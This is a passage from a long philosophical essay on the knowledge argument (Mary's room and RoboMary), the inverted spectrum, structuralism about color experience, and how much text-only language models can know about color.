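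Torin Alter accepts that the locked RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like, but objects in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience* that she doesn't deduce it. Jackson's argument assumes that nobody could deduce what red is like from the physical facts, not that seeing colors is the only way to find out. A robot that finds out without deducing it or seeing colors is therefore not a counterexample.

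Alter illustrates the difference with geometry. One person proves from Euclid's axioms that the angles of a trapezoid add up to 360 degrees. Another gets a device from a time-traveling neuroscientist that puts her brain into the state of someone who knows the answer. The device works only if she thinks about the axioms for a few seconds. Both people end up knowing the sum, and both used the axioms, but only the first deduced it. He thinks RoboMary is more like the second person, because she uses her physical knowledge to change herself.

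Alter turns this into a dilemma for any version of the story. If the state Mary puts herself into contains information about what red is like, she has not deduced that information from the physical facts. If the state doesn't contain it, it is hard to see how being in it would help her. Until she enters state B, he argues, she should be as puzzled about what it contains as she is about red itself, since for all she knows it could be knowledge of what green is like.

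Alter is right about what Jackson's argument needs. In *Mind And Illusion*, Jackson describes the Mary story as a way to make vivid a claim about "lack of deducibility". The objection also exposes a gap in Dennett's case. He says Mary *deduced*, in thousands of steps, what red looks like, but his worked example shows a robot reprogramming itself and gives no step of that deduction.

Alter and Sven Walter put the objection to Dennett while he was still revising the essay, and Alter quotes his reply from a 2007 version. Dennett doubted that the objection matters, because it relies on an "extravagant distinction" between pure deduction and other kinds of "knowledgeable self-enlightenment". Alter answers that the distinction is ordinary and matters here. If the world is entirely physical, the physical facts must make all the other facts true, and arguably someone who knew the physical facts could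 deduce the rest.

Dennett could make a better reply. The person with the device doesn't need to understand anything about the brain state it gives her, but RoboMary has to calculate state B in full before she can enter it. By then she knows what would cause it and everything it would lead her to think, say and do. If that is all there is to know about state B, she had completed her deduction before she changed herself, and the change only let her use the result more easily. If there is more to know, Alter is right that she couldn't have known it beforehand.

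RoboMary can't settle the argument, because whether her deduction was complete depends on *functionalism*, the view that a mental state is nothing more than its causes and effects. Michael Beaton reaches a similar diagnosis in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005). He thinks the flaw in Dennett's reasoning concerns functionalism itself and Dennett's denial that there is any "fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

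### Recognizing blue and knowing what it is like

Mary could also pass the banana test without knowing beforehand what blue is like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* describes a version in which she scans her own brain and sees that its activity matches that of people seeing blue. This makes step 5 easy, since she no longer has to identify the color from her experience. But she could read the same result from someone else's scan without ever seeing a color, so passing the test this way is no evidence that she knew what blue would look like.

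The same problem arises without a scanner. Suppose Mary notices that her pulse has slowed in a way she had predicted only for blue. She can conclude that the color in front of her is the one people call "blue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a defender of Jackson could say Mary then forms a new concept of blue from the experience and connects it with everything she already knew, such as which wavelengths produce it. On this account, she gains many new beliefs about blue, which suggests that her earlier knowledge was incomplete.

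Dennett considers a similar objection from the philosopher Howard Robinson, who distinguishes between knowing how one would react and knowing what an experience is like. Dennett answers that nobody has yet explained or defended this distinction. He writes that if Mary knew everything about how she would react, it is "far from clear" that she wouldn't know what the experience would be like.

That answer keeps Dennett's position tenable, but the story gives no independent reason to accept it. Mary would say "this one is blue" whether she had known all along what blue looks like or had just worked out which color she was seeing. Even her lack of surprise is ambiguous, because a person can correctly predict every reaction to something and still learn from it.

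Jackson later gave up his argument against physicalism. His *Postscript on Qualia* attributes the intuition that Mary learns something to the unusual way she gets her information. People normally have to combine many observations to learn about relations and causal roles. For example, a traveler who lands in Chicago needs a good deal of information to find out whether the weather is typical for the time of year. Seeing red apparently gives Mary this kind of information all at once, so she mistakes it for knowledge of something new. If that is right, Mary could feel strongly that she had discovered something even if the physical facts had left nothing out.

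### What Mary knows and what a text-only model has

Jackson credits Mary with knowing everything in completed physics, chemistry and neurophysiology, and all the causal and relational facts that follow from it. The similarities among colors are a small part of this knowledge. She also knows which light produces each response in the brain and what that response causes.

Dennett, too, treats similarity as one part of what there is to know about color. In *Qualia Disqualified*, he imagines a machine that stores the red of the American flag as number 163 and the red of Santa Claus's suit as 172. It subtracts the first from the second, gets 9, and interprets this to mean that Santa's red is somewhat deeper. Dennett sees no important difference in kind between this and what people do when they compare colors from memory. But he calls the machine's color space impoverished because it has few of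 the associations and built-in biases of a human one. A blue might put someone on edge, for example, because it was the color of a car she once crashed. Mary would have to know about reactions like this as well.

Knowing how similar colors are to one another would help Mary little in the banana story. Suppose she has a perfect table of the distances between colors and knows that bananas are yellow, but knows nothing else about color. She could still tell that a deep blue banana was the wrong color, because she has seen grays and can judge lightness. Pure screen yellow has a CIELAB lightness of about 97 and pure screen blue only 32, so the banana would look much too dark. If her captors chose a pale blue as light as a real banana, she would lose this clue. She could learn from the table that blue is far from yellow, but not which of the two she was looking at.

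The color structure found in text-only models is a rough version of that table. Models also know other things about color, such as the usual colors of many objects and some of the science of vision. The comparison with Mary looks like this:

| What Mary has in Dennett's story | What text-only models have |
|---|---|
| All the similarities among colors | A partial match, with rank correlations of about 0.25 between color-word vectors and CIELAB |
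| The usual colors of things | Many of them, though early models often got them wrong |
| How light from an object affects the eye and brain | Whatever people have written about it |
| How she herself would react to each color | No color vision, so no such reactions to know about |
| Every physical fact | A small and uneven selection, with errors |

The missing link between a stimulus and an internal response matters most for the banana. A hex code fills part of the gap because a model can turn it into a color name, but the code is already text, while Mary has to get from light to a name. If engineers connected a camera to a text-only model without further training, a picture of a blue banana would produce numbers that the model had never learned to associate with the word "blue". RoboMary would know in advance exactly which numbers to expect. It is a separate question whether the pattern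 of similarities could identify a color without such a link.

Models also lack Mary's knowledge of herself. When a model describes how a color feels, it can draw on what people have written about their own reactions, so the description tells us little about any reactions of its own. A text-only model also has no visual system, whereas Mary has a working one that has never received colored light, and RoboMary lacks only color cameras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even if physical knowledge enabled Mary to imagine colors, it arguably wouldn't do so for someone whose visual system was unsuited to visual experience. The model is more like that person than like Mary.

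Catching the trick takes less precision than knowing every shade in advance, because even a coarse map of color similarity separates blue from yellow. To know every shade, Mary would have to make exact predictions even for similar colors such as violet and lavender, where the models' distances are unreliable.

The results from language models give some support to Dennett's modest claim. He traces the idea that knowledge of color has to come through the eyes back to Locke, and he thinks people accept it without evidence. Even fairly small models trained only to predict words recover part of how colors are arranged. Many people who accept the idea would probably have guessed that such models could learn which color words occur together but nothing about that arrangement. Intuition is therefore an unreliable guide to how much a description can convey, and it deserves even less trust when the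 description is supposed to contain every physical fact.

But Dennett's opponents already allow Mary this knowledge. Jackson accepted in 1986 that lectures on black-and-white television could teach her that the quality we call "yellow" differs from the one we call "blue" nearly as much as white differs from black. He denied only that they could teach her everything about those qualities. Dennett's strong claim depends on Mary's complete knowledge of how light would affect her own brain, so the models provide no evidence for it. Even the billions of words he imagined have so far given text-only models only a rough map of the colors, with no way to tell where a blue banana belongs on it.

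## Whether similarities alone fix which color is which

Mary might still be able to place a new color on her map by comparing it with other colors. Whether this works depends on how many ways one set of distances can be matched to another.

If three items are all the same distance apart, and three others are separated by that same distance, any one-to-one pairing of the two sets preserves every distance. The first item has three possible partners, the second has two and the third has one, so there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 equally good pairings.

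Suppose A and B are 2 apart, B and C are 3 apart, and A and C are 4 apart, and the distances are the same for X and Y, Y and Z, and X and Z. A and B must match X and Y in some order, because no other pair is 2 apart. B and C must likewise match Y and Z. B is in both pairs, so it must match Y, the only one shared by X and Y and by Y and Z. A then matches X and C matches Z, so only one matching is possible.

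In general, the number of perfect matches equals the number of ways to rearrange one set without changing any distance. Mathematicians call these rearrangements symmetries and count leaving everything in place as one.

An even ring of six hues, like the invented one used earlier to explain word statistics, has 12 symmetries, or rearrangements that keep every distance the same. Red can move to any of the six places, and orange can then take either place beside it, which determines where the other four go. One symmetry is a half turn, which swaps red with green, orange with blue, and yellow with purple. Someone who had only the distances therefore could not work out which hue is red. Adding black and white, each equally far from all six hues, doubles the number of symmetries to 24, because those two can also trade places.

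Real colors are less evenly spaced. In CIELAB, the distances around the ring of pure screen colors, from red through yellow, green, cyan, blue and magenta back to red, are about 114, 66, 105, 169, 58 and 129. No rotation or reflection of the ring preserves these distances. CIELAB is unreliable at such large distances, and these colors are partly a product of how screens work, but the CIELAB formula would have to be badly wrong for the colors to be evenly spaced.

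Even if there is only one perfect match, it can be hard to find. Small errors in the distances can swap two neighboring colors, as in the earlier example with red, orange and blue.

### The inverted spectrum

John Locke raised the philosophical version of this problem in 1689. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia* recounts, he imagined that a violet might give one man the experience that a marigold gives another, and vice versa. Both men would call violets blue and marigolds yellow and sort flowers equally well. Locke concluded that nobody could discover the difference.

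Philosophers have used such cases to argue against functionalism. If two people's color experiences could have all the same causes and effects but differ in what they are like, an experience must be more than its causes and effects. The usual modern case is a half turn of the hue circle, so that tomatoes look to one person the way grass looks to everyone else. A smaller turn would be detectable. A 45-degree turn, for example, would replace pure red, which doesn't look like a mixture of anything, with orange, which looks like a mixture of red and yellow.

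The half turn would be detectable because color space is uneven. Yellow is most vivid when it is light, while blue and red are most vivid when they are darker. Someone with a half-turned hue circle would therefore say that the most vivid "blues" are lighter than the most vivid "yellows", contrary to what other people say. People can also distinguish more hues between blue and red than between yellow and green, so the half turn would make several bluish reds look like the same yellowish green, and the inverted person could not tell those reds apart as other people can.

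The philosopher Bernard Harrison first raised this kind of objection in 1967, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*. In the notes, an inversion counts as detectable if it would make any difference, however subtle, to how people name or sort colors. So even if every inversion is detectable in this sense, it doesn't follow that anyone could tell whether one has occurred.

In 1999 the psychologist Stephen Palmer pointed out three inversions that avoid the problem of light yellow. One reverses only red and green. Another reverses blue and yellow along with black and white, so that light, vivid yellow trades places with dark, vivid blue. The third combines the first two. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists further asymmetries that might make even these inversions detectable. A dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different color, while a dark blue is still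 blue. A pale bluish red is pink, while a pale greenish yellow looks much like a vivid one. Red also seems warm and blue cool, perhaps for reasons other than learned associations.

Defenders of the argument can make it without relying on human color vision. Sydney Shoemaker suggested that a person who saw only in black, white and gray could have those shades reversed. Ned Block argued that functionalism fails if there could be *any* creatures with a symmetrical color space, even if ours isn't one. David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon replied that every possible space of perceived qualities must be asymmetrical, which would defeat both suggestions. Their claim is much stronger than the facts about human vision can support. In *On the Coherence of Inversion*, Littlejohn examines one attempted proof that undetectable inversion is impossible and finds that it proves too much. He concludes that even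 someone sympathetic to functionalism can reasonably remain agnostic.

Palmer also drew a more general conclusion, which he called the *isomorphism constraint*. Two sets of things are isomorphic if they have the same structure. Behavior can show how a person's color experiences are related to one another, but two people could have the same relations among different experiences, and no behavioral test would reveal it. This could happen even if the structure has no symmetry, because the other person's experiences could be ones we never have, rather than ours in a different order.

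The replies to Palmer disagree about whether this makes sense. Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, argues that nobody can coherently specify two different sets of experiences with exactly the same relations, so the case isn't logically possible. Lockhead and Huettel (1999), in *Isomorphisms and subjective colors*, answer that the barrier Palmer describes affects all knowledge, not just knowledge of other minds, and matters less as theories improve. They also compared pigment colors with the illusory colors people see in flickering bars, and found that people perceived much the same relations in both. That is good evidence that the relations are stable, but Palmer already grants that experiments can discover them.

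### Is my "red" your "red"?

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) tested part of this dispute experimentally in *Is my "red" your "red"?*. They used unsupervised alignment, so one person's red could be matched with another's green, or with something between orange and pink.

The researchers used the same human ratings of 93 colors that they compared with GPT-4's. Each person rated at most 162 of the 4,371 pairs (counting each color paired with itself), far too few to map one person's color space, so the researchers compared groups. They randomly drew two separate groups of 128 people, estimated a table of color distances for each and aligned the tables. They repeated this 20 times for each kind of comparison.

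In the table below, the correlations come from one example of each comparison, and the matching rates are averages over all 20. In the last two columns, a color counts as matched if the right partner was among its three or five strongest candidates.

| Groups compared | Correlation | Exact match | In the top three | In the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 0.88 | 51% | 83% | 94% |
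| Color-blind with color-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with color-blind | 0.66 | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 0 | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

If a half turn of the hue circle were a symmetry of people's ratings, the correct match and the inverted one would have fit equally well. The algorithm nearly always matched colors with themselves or with close neighbors, so the asymmetries are large enough to measure. But some of the asymmetries may come from the choice of colors. Removing one hue from an evenly spaced ring of six reduces its symmetries from 12 to 2, and any selection of 93 colors probably covers some regions more densely than others.

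Kawakita and colleagues attribute the poor match between typical and color-blind groups to reds and greens, which are close together for color-blind people and far apart for everyone else. Small samples can't explain the poor match, since groups of the same size matched well within each population.

When Kawakita and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people, 91 percent of the colors matched, compared with 51 percent for two groups of people. The lower figure probably reflects noise more than real differences between the groups, because each group of 128 supplied fewer than five ratings per pair, while the comparison with GPT-4 used the ratings of all 426 people with typical color vision. The gap therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4 is closer to people than they are to one another.

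The group averages also can't show whether two particular people have the same color space. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that testing this would take more than 4,000 ratings per person, and the University of Tokyo describes such comparisons as the team's next step. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers made a separate three-dimensional map for each person from that person's judgments of 58 colors. Each map predicted judgments that the researchers had held back well, so people may well differ in ways that an average hides.

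In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen objects to the conclusion that people with the same color structure see the same colors. He attributes to Kawakita and colleagues the hypothesis that experiences with the same overall structure are identical, but they treat a match as necessary for having the same experiences, not as sufficient. They also warn that similarity ratings may partly reflect concepts rather than experience. This matters because, as described earlier, color-blind people gave typical ratings for color names but different ones for the colors themselves.

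### Why one banana is not enough

People learn which color name goes with which color experience because someone points at, say, a fire engine and says "red". Roads and Love (2019), in *Learning as the Unsupervised Alignment of Conceptual Systems*, asked whether a learner could match words to things without such pointing. For the names of everyday things, they built one set of vectors from web text and another from photographs, based on which things tend to appear together. If dogs and cats often appear together in both the text and the photographs, the learner has a clue to which word belongs with which picture.

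Roads and Love could calculate how well the two tables of similarities agree under any pairing of words with pictures. They knew the correct pairing, so they could check whether more accurate pairings produced better agreement. The correlation between accuracy and agreement rose with the number of concepts, from 0.16 with 10 concepts to 0.67 with 30, 0.96 with 100 and 0.98 with 300.

A concept is easier to identify from its distances to other concepts when there are more of them. With only two concepts, there is a single distance, which stays the same if they are swapped, so it can't be used to tell which is which. Swaps between similar concepts are also harder to rule out than swaps between very different ones. Swapping two fruits lowered the agreement by about 0.16 percent, compared with 1.31 percent for swapping a fruit with something from another group, such as a musical instrument.

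These results show that the similarities contain information about the correct pairing, but not that a learner would find it. Roads and Love scored samples of pairings at each level of accuracy, which is easier than searching all possible pairings for the best one. Most of their image vectors came from labels people attached to the photographs, not from the pixels.

The same reasoning explains why Mary can't identify the banana from structure alone. She can compare its color only with black, white and gray. In CIELAB, the squared distance from a color to a gray of lightness G is

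(L − G)² + a² + b²

The last two terms add up to the square of the color's chroma, so the distance depends on lightness and chroma but not on hue. For example, a pale blue (L = 75, a = 0, b = −30) and a pale yellow (L = 75, a = 0, b = 30) are both about 39 units from a middle gray with an L of 50. Comparing the banana with every gray would tell Mary how light and how colorful it is, but not whether it is blue or yellow.

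The unevenness of color space would help Mary identify the color of some bananas. A color that is both very light and very vivid is more likely to be yellow than blue. But she would have to judge vividness correctly the first time she saw a vivid color, and a muted blue would not give her this clue.

The outcome would be different if they first left her alone with a large paint chart without names. She could judge which patches look alike, build a table of distances between them, and match it to the one she had memorized. If she did about as well as the groups of 128 people, she would identify only half the patches exactly, but nearly all her errors would be close ones, so she could tell blue from yellow and would catch the trick. But by then she would have seen blue, and she would have learned only its name from the memorized table.

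Links between colors and other things would reduce the number of samples she needs. On the evenly spaced ring of six hues, knowing which one people associate with heat would fix red and leave only two symmetries. A second link, say from blue to cold, would leave one. *Out of sight but not out of mind* (1999), another reply to Palmer, argues that color experience depends on relations both inside and outside color space. Roads and Love found a similar benefit when they added sound to text and images. The score for 10 concepts rose from 0.50 to 0.61, where 1 means that no wrong pairing beats the right one.

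Mary's knowledge of her reactions to blue is a link of this kind. If she could recognize a single one of those reactions, she would not need the chart to identify blue.

A text-only model connected to a camera would be in a worse position than Mary with her chart. Huh and colleagues found a rough resemblance between color maps from text and from pixels, but they compared only 20 color words and used the names to line the maps up. Without the names, 20 words would probably be too few to match the maps, judging by Roads and Love's results for 10 and 30 concepts. Adding object words such as "banana", "lemon" and "grass" might help by lengthening every color's signature, but the camera system would then need to sort objects into kinds as well as detect colors.

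### Structuralism about experience

But if color space has no symmetries, someone who knows all the similarities between colors can describe each color in a way that fits no other. *Structuralists* about experience conclude that this description is complete, because they think what an experience is like consists entirely in its relations to other experiences. On this view, red is whatever has a certain degree of similarity to orange, a certain degree to blue, and so on for all the other colors.

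It is hard to imagine red looking exactly as it does now while being more similar to blue than to orange. The look and the similarities seem to change together, which is a good reason to take structuralism seriously. A weaker version is also useful in research. The philosophers Sascha Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre have argued for a structural constraint on the search for the brain processes behind experience, and Kawakita and colleagues borrow the idea when they treat matching structures as a condition for having the same experiences. They leave open whether some part of an experience lies outside all its relations.

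A description can fit only one thing without capturing everything about it. "The tallest person in the village" may pick out exactly one woman, but there is much more to her than her height. Asymmetry in color space therefore doesn't establish the structuralists' conclusion, although it does remove an obstacle to it, because a symmetrical space would contain different colors with the same description.

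The mathematician Max Newman made a deeper objection to a different kind of structuralism, Bertrand Russell's view that we can know only the structure of the physical world beyond our experience. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*, Newman (1928) replied that this would be almost no knowledge. He relied on a theorem, quoted in *Is Structure Not Enough*, that any collection with enough things in it has relations with any structure you like.

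A simple example with 93 coins proves this for color. If we put a slip of paper with a different color name under each coin, in any order, and define the "distance" between two coins as the distance between the colors on their slips, the coins have exactly the structure of the 93 colors. This relation is artificial, but in logic, a relation is only a list of which things go with which, and that list exists whether or not anyone writes it down. Any 93 things therefore have *some* relations with the structure of color, so learning that they do tells us nothing beyond their number.

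Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of Russell's claim that we know only structure. If Russell meant only that some suitable relations exist, then we know only how many objects there are. If he meant that we know the structure of the relations that actually hold, our knowledge is far from trivial, but we still don't know which objects have those relations. The second reading fits a table of color distances without names. The table is informative, since color-blind people's ratings produce a different one, but it doesn't identify the colors.

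The CIELAB coordinates of 93 colors have exactly the distances that CIELAB assigns to those colors, but the coordinates are not themselves colored. Structure is also not enough for color experience, because otherwise a spreadsheet containing these coordinates would have color experience.

Structuralists can answer that the relations have to be real similarities between experiences, the kind a person notices when orange looks more like red than like blue. Relations among coins or spreadsheet rows aren't similarities between experiences, so both examples fail. Viger (1999) gives a related answer to Palmer's "color machine", an imaginary device that is supposed to share the structure of human color experience without having any experience itself. He argues that Palmer greatly underestimates how complex a system with the same structure would have to be.

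The answer works against the coins, but it is open to a common complaint that Smithson (2017) reports in *Newman's Objection and the No Miracles Argument*, that replies to Newman give up the spirit of structuralism. Felt similarity isn't a mathematical relation, and it would not count as structural by Alter's strict definition. The structuralist now says that experiences consist in relations that only experiences can have.

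That isn't circular, but it shifts the disagreement to one about explanation. Critics think two colors are similar *because* of how each looks, while structuralists think each color looks as it does because of its similarities to the others. No table of similarities could decide between them, since both sides expect the same table.

*Is structure not enough?* offers another defense of Russell, arguing that Newman hasn't shown structural claims to be uninformative and that structure may be all we can know. The second claim is plausible for electrons, which nobody experiences directly, but less so for the look of red, which people who see red do seem to experience directly.

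### What each side should conclude about a text-only model

A structuralist who accepts any kind of relation would have to credit a good enough language model with color experience, and even a spreadsheet that encoded the same relations, which few would want to do. A structuralist who requires felt similarities has no reason to credit the model with color experience, because the measured relations are between vectors or typed ratings. Kawakita and colleagues say that the match they found with GPT-4 doesn't show that it is conscious or has human qualia, and Allen agrees. Critics of structuralism also reject that inference, since they don't think matching structures would be enough to show that even two people have the same color experiences.

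Critics and structuralists disagree about what a model with a perfect color structure would know. Critics should say that it would know how colors are related but nothing about what any of them is like. Structuralists should say that it would know everything there is to know about what red is like, provided it also understood what kind of similarity the distances measure. Mary meets that condition. She knows what it is for one thing to look more like another because she has seen light gray look more like white than like black. A model trained only on text has read about things looking alike, and the two sides would still disagree about whether that is enough to meet the condition.

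A model's words could still be about colors even if it knows nothing of how they look. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) discusses Stevan Harnad's example of someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more unfamiliar symbols, and the relations between the symbols never reveal what any of them stands for. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some language models can escape this problem, especially those trained further on human feedback, because the models' internal states have the right kind of causal history connecting them to the world. They don't claim that the models understand anything.

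If the history of a word's use can determine what it refers to, the model's vector for "red" stands for red rather than green because the word came from people who were mostly looking at red things when they used it. This would be true even if color space were perfectly symmetrical and similarities alone couldn't distinguish red from green. But that history doesn't give the model a way to recognize the color.

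## What seeing color would add

Most philosophers who write about Mary agree that she gains something when she first sees red, but they disagree about whether it is a skill, a direct awareness of the color or a new way of thinking about facts she already knew. Each answer implies something different about what a system with only the similarity structure of color would lack.

### Knowing how to recognize and imagine red

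David Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, uses the example of Vegemite, a yeast spread whose taste no science lesson can teach to someone who has never tried it. Lewis denies that tasting it provides information, because information rules out possibilities and he thinks the taste rules out none that a complete science had left open. The taster instead gains abilities, such as recognizing Vegemite, imagining its taste and predicting whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. *What Experience Teaches* (Lewis 1988) lists the abilities to remember, imagine and recognize an experience. Laurence Nemirow had proposed a simpler version, in which knowing what an experience is like means knowing how to imagine having it. On either version, Mary learns no new fact when she first sees color, so her case doesn't refute physicalism.

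Lewis compares people to a machine with two parts. One is a data bank that stores what it is told and reasons about it. The other makes a template of any pattern someone shows it and uses the template to recognize the pattern later. This machine could have a complete description of a pattern without being able to make a template from it. A text-only model is like the data bank, though its description of color is far from complete.

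Researchers can test some of these abilities in a model. They could test recognition by attaching a camera and asking the model to name colored patches, which a text-only model couldn't do without further training. They could test memory by showing the model a shade and later asking it to pick that shade out from similar ones.

Imagination is harder to test because only its results are observable. In *Artificial Phantasia*, McCarty and Morales (2025) gave 60 puzzles in words to 100 people and a range of language models. In one, the solver pictures a capital D, turns it 90 degrees to the left and attaches a J to the bottom, which makes an umbrella. Psychologists have argued that this task requires mental images. People averaged 2.85 points out of 5, GPT-5 averaged 3.35 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 3.65. GPT-5 dropped to 2.04 with only minimal reasoning, and OpenAI's o3 did worse when it had to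 draw each step. McCarty and Morales conclude that reasoning in language may be enough for the task.

The best models in this study had also learned from images, so the study doesn't show what text alone can do. Qwen 3, which takes only text, averaged 1.58, but a version that also takes images did not do significantly better. The results do show that success on an imagery task is weak evidence of imagery. The same is true of people, since the 1 to 4 percent who report having no conscious mental images do almost as well on such tasks as everyone else.

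As a functionalist, Lewis could consider a model's internal states as well as its answers. He could count a state as imagining red if it did everything that imagining red does in people. Researchers could look for such a state by changing a model's vectors and watching the effects. But if imagining red also requires a felt quality beyond any causal role, no such experiment could detect that quality.

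The philosopher Earl Conee's example of Martha is a serious problem for the ability view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Martha has never seen cherry red, but she is very good at visualizing shades between ones she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine it, but Conee says that she doesn't know what it is like until she does. In the same way, a person who can multiply 17 by 23 doesn't know the product before working it out. If Conee is right, having the abilities is not enough to know what seeing a color is like, and a model that passed every test of those abilities might still lack what Mary gains.

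### Colors without names and names without colors

Conee himself thinks Mary gains acquaintance with the color quality itself. He treats this as a third kind of knowledge, besides facts and skills, and thinks she could know every fact about the quality beforehand. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* points out that some languages have separate verbs for factual knowledge and acquaintance. Portuguese, for example, uses *saber* for facts and *conhecer* for people and places.

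The same paper describes a "Chromophobe Mary", who has become afraid of seeing colors. Before leaving her room, she makes lenses that keep everything black and white but print the name of each object's color in her view. She can point at the sky or a wall and correctly say "blue" or "turquoise". If she gains anything when she takes the lenses off years later, it can't be the ability to apply color words correctly, because she could already do that.

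A text-only model with a color sensor that reported color names would be in much the same position as Chromophobe Mary. It would immediately recognize that the blue banana was a trick, but on the acquaintance view, it would still lack awareness of blue itself.

Martine Nida-Rümelin describes the reverse case. Marianna leaves a black-and-white room for one with chairs, tables and abstract paintings in arbitrary colors. She sees red and blue but can't tell which is which, because nothing in the room has a typical color. *Mary and Propositional Knowledge* objects that a scientist with all the physical facts could work it out from, say, the chemistry of the paint. The objection is fair if Marianna is supposed to know everything Mary knows, but a less well-informed person could easily be in her position. Acquaintance with a color and the ability to name it can therefore each occur without the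 other, so a naming test can't measure acquaintance.

Marianna also raises a difficulty for Conee. Shown four colored slides, she might guess that the sky looks to other people the way the red slide looks to her. She would be wrong, and she would learn something when she found out. Acquaintance seems to make new true or false beliefs possible, so Mary appears to gain factual knowledge after all. Conee could answer that Mary already knew the same facts in other words, but his view would then be close to the next one.

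### A new concept for an old fact

Many physicalists accept that Mary gains factual knowledge but deny that the fact itself is new. Someone can know that the morning star is a planet without knowing that the evening star is one, although both are Venus. On this view, Mary similarly knew all about a brain process and can now think of it as "this experience".

In the most influential version, from the 1990s, Brian Loar argues that Mary acquires a *phenomenal concept*, a way of thinking about an experience that consists in being able to recognize it when it occurs. A person can have this concept of red only after experiencing red. A text-only model would therefore lack it, however well it placed red among the other colors.

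The comparison with Venus creates a problem because "morning star" and "evening star" pick out the planet by different properties, its visibility in the morning and its visibility in the evening. If Mary's two concepts work like that, the new one picks out the experience by a property that her complete physical knowledge left out, which again threatens physicalism. Loar replies that a phenomenal concept refers directly, because the experience itself triggers it, with no further property involved. Critics such as Joseph Levine answer that triggering doesn't explain how the quality is present to Mary's mind. Smoke also triggers a smoke alarm directly, but nobody thinks the alarm is aware of what smoke is like. This seems to be the hardest objection for Loar to meet.

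Derek Ball and Michael Tye deny that concepts of this special kind exist. They argue that Mary already had the ordinary concept of red in her room, because people can borrow a concept from other speakers while understanding it poorly. Torin Alter replies that what matters is mastering the concept, and that Mary doesn't master it until she sees red. If Ball and Tye are right, a text-only model that has concepts at all could have the same concept of red as a sighted person but understand it less well.

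Seeing color would add the least on Dennett's view. A system with only color structure would still lack most of the causal knowledge he credits to Mary, but a long enough text could convey all of it, and he thinks there is nothing further to know.

C. D. Broad described a difficult case for this view in 1925. He imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability that could perceive the structure of atoms. It would know exactly what ammonia does to the lining of the nose and to the nerves, but Broad thought it could not predict what ammonia smells like. Unlike RoboMary, the archangel need not have a brain that it could put into the right state, or even a nose. Dennett would have to say that it knows the smell just from knowing all the effects. Many people find that incredible, though Dennett would say they are again failing to imagine what complete knowledge involves.

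### Hume's missing shade of blue

Hume, the 18th-century Scottish philosopher, held that every simple idea is a copy of an earlier sensation, so a blind man can form no notion of colors. He then described an exception, a man who has seen every shade of blue but one. When the man sees the other shades arranged from darkest to lightest, he notices that one step is larger than the rest. Hume thought few would deny that the man could form an idea of the missing shade by imagination, but he considered the case too unusual to change his general rule.

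The first part of this feat, locating the missing shade, requires only structure. Suppose the blues differ only in lightness, with CIELAB values of 30, 40, 60 and 70. The steps are 10, 20 and 10, so the missing shade has a lightness of 50. A model can do the same arithmetic with hex codes to find that #0000BB is halfway between #0000AA and #0000CC.

The man then has to turn "halfway between these two" into an image, and he can start from two blues he has seen. A text-trained model has seen no colors to start from, so it is missing every shade on its map in the way that he is missing one. Mary is in between, since she could presumably imagine a missing gray while still in her room.

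*Imagining novel colours* argues, in the spirit of Lewis, that seeing neighboring colors helps a person imagine a new one because experience teaches a skill, the ability to conceive of the space in which the new color would fall. It rejects the view that experience supplies ingredients for imagination to mix. On this account, structure matters more than it would if imagination needed only ingredients. But a model can represent the positions of colors without being able to imagine the colors at those positions.

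In *A thought experiment*, Dennett says that Hume's missing shade of blue only seems to be an anomaly. It troubled Hume because he treated colors as simple, whereas color experience is made up of parts. The man who imagines the shade would then be combining familiar parts in a new way. This explains his success but doesn't make the model's task any easier, because the model hasn't experienced the parts either.

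*A Test* (2015) describes an experiment meant to settle the matter. Seventy-two students had to work out the ratio of black to white in shades missing from a series of 236. In the hardest condition, only four got a missing shade right, and all four reported above-average experience with art. This fits the idea that supplying a missing shade is a skill. But the students had almost certainly seen similar grays before, and a person can estimate a mixing ratio without picturing the result.

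### Can a system think about color without senses?

Chalmers argues that thinking in general doesn't require senses. The 11th-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in the air, unable to see anything or feel even his own limbs, and thought this man would still know that he existed. Chalmers goes further and imagines a *pure thinker* that has never had any senses or mental images. It seems conceivable that such a being could judge that one plus one is two, and Chalmers thinks this makes such a being possible unless something about the nature of thought rules it out.

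The best case against the possibility of a pure thinker, one without senses, is the theory that all concepts are partly made of sensory experience. Chalmers accepts this for some concepts, such as red, but finds it implausible for "two" or "and". A pure thinker could therefore think about numbers, causes and its own existence. If it could also use language, it could think about particular people and substances that others had told it about, but its grasp of red would still be partial.

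Chalmers uses Mary to argue that this gap need not affect performance. When she leaves the room, she gains a new experience and a new concept. If she is an ordinary person with limited powers of reasoning, these may help her answer questions about color that used to be difficult. But if she reasons perfectly, it is unclear that she could answer any question she couldn't answer before. At most, she might be faster. He likewise expects two powerful language models with the same information, one as images and the other as text, to do about equally well on questions in words.

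The condition about having the same information matters because real text leaves out much of what a photograph shows. Chalmers also cites work by Ellie Pavlick and her colleagues, including the 2021 study of color words, as suggesting that text-only and multimodal models have color spaces of nearly the same structure. That study found only a modest match with CIELAB, which doesn't support so strong a claim. But his argument is about what is possible in principle, so it doesn't depend on how good today's models are.

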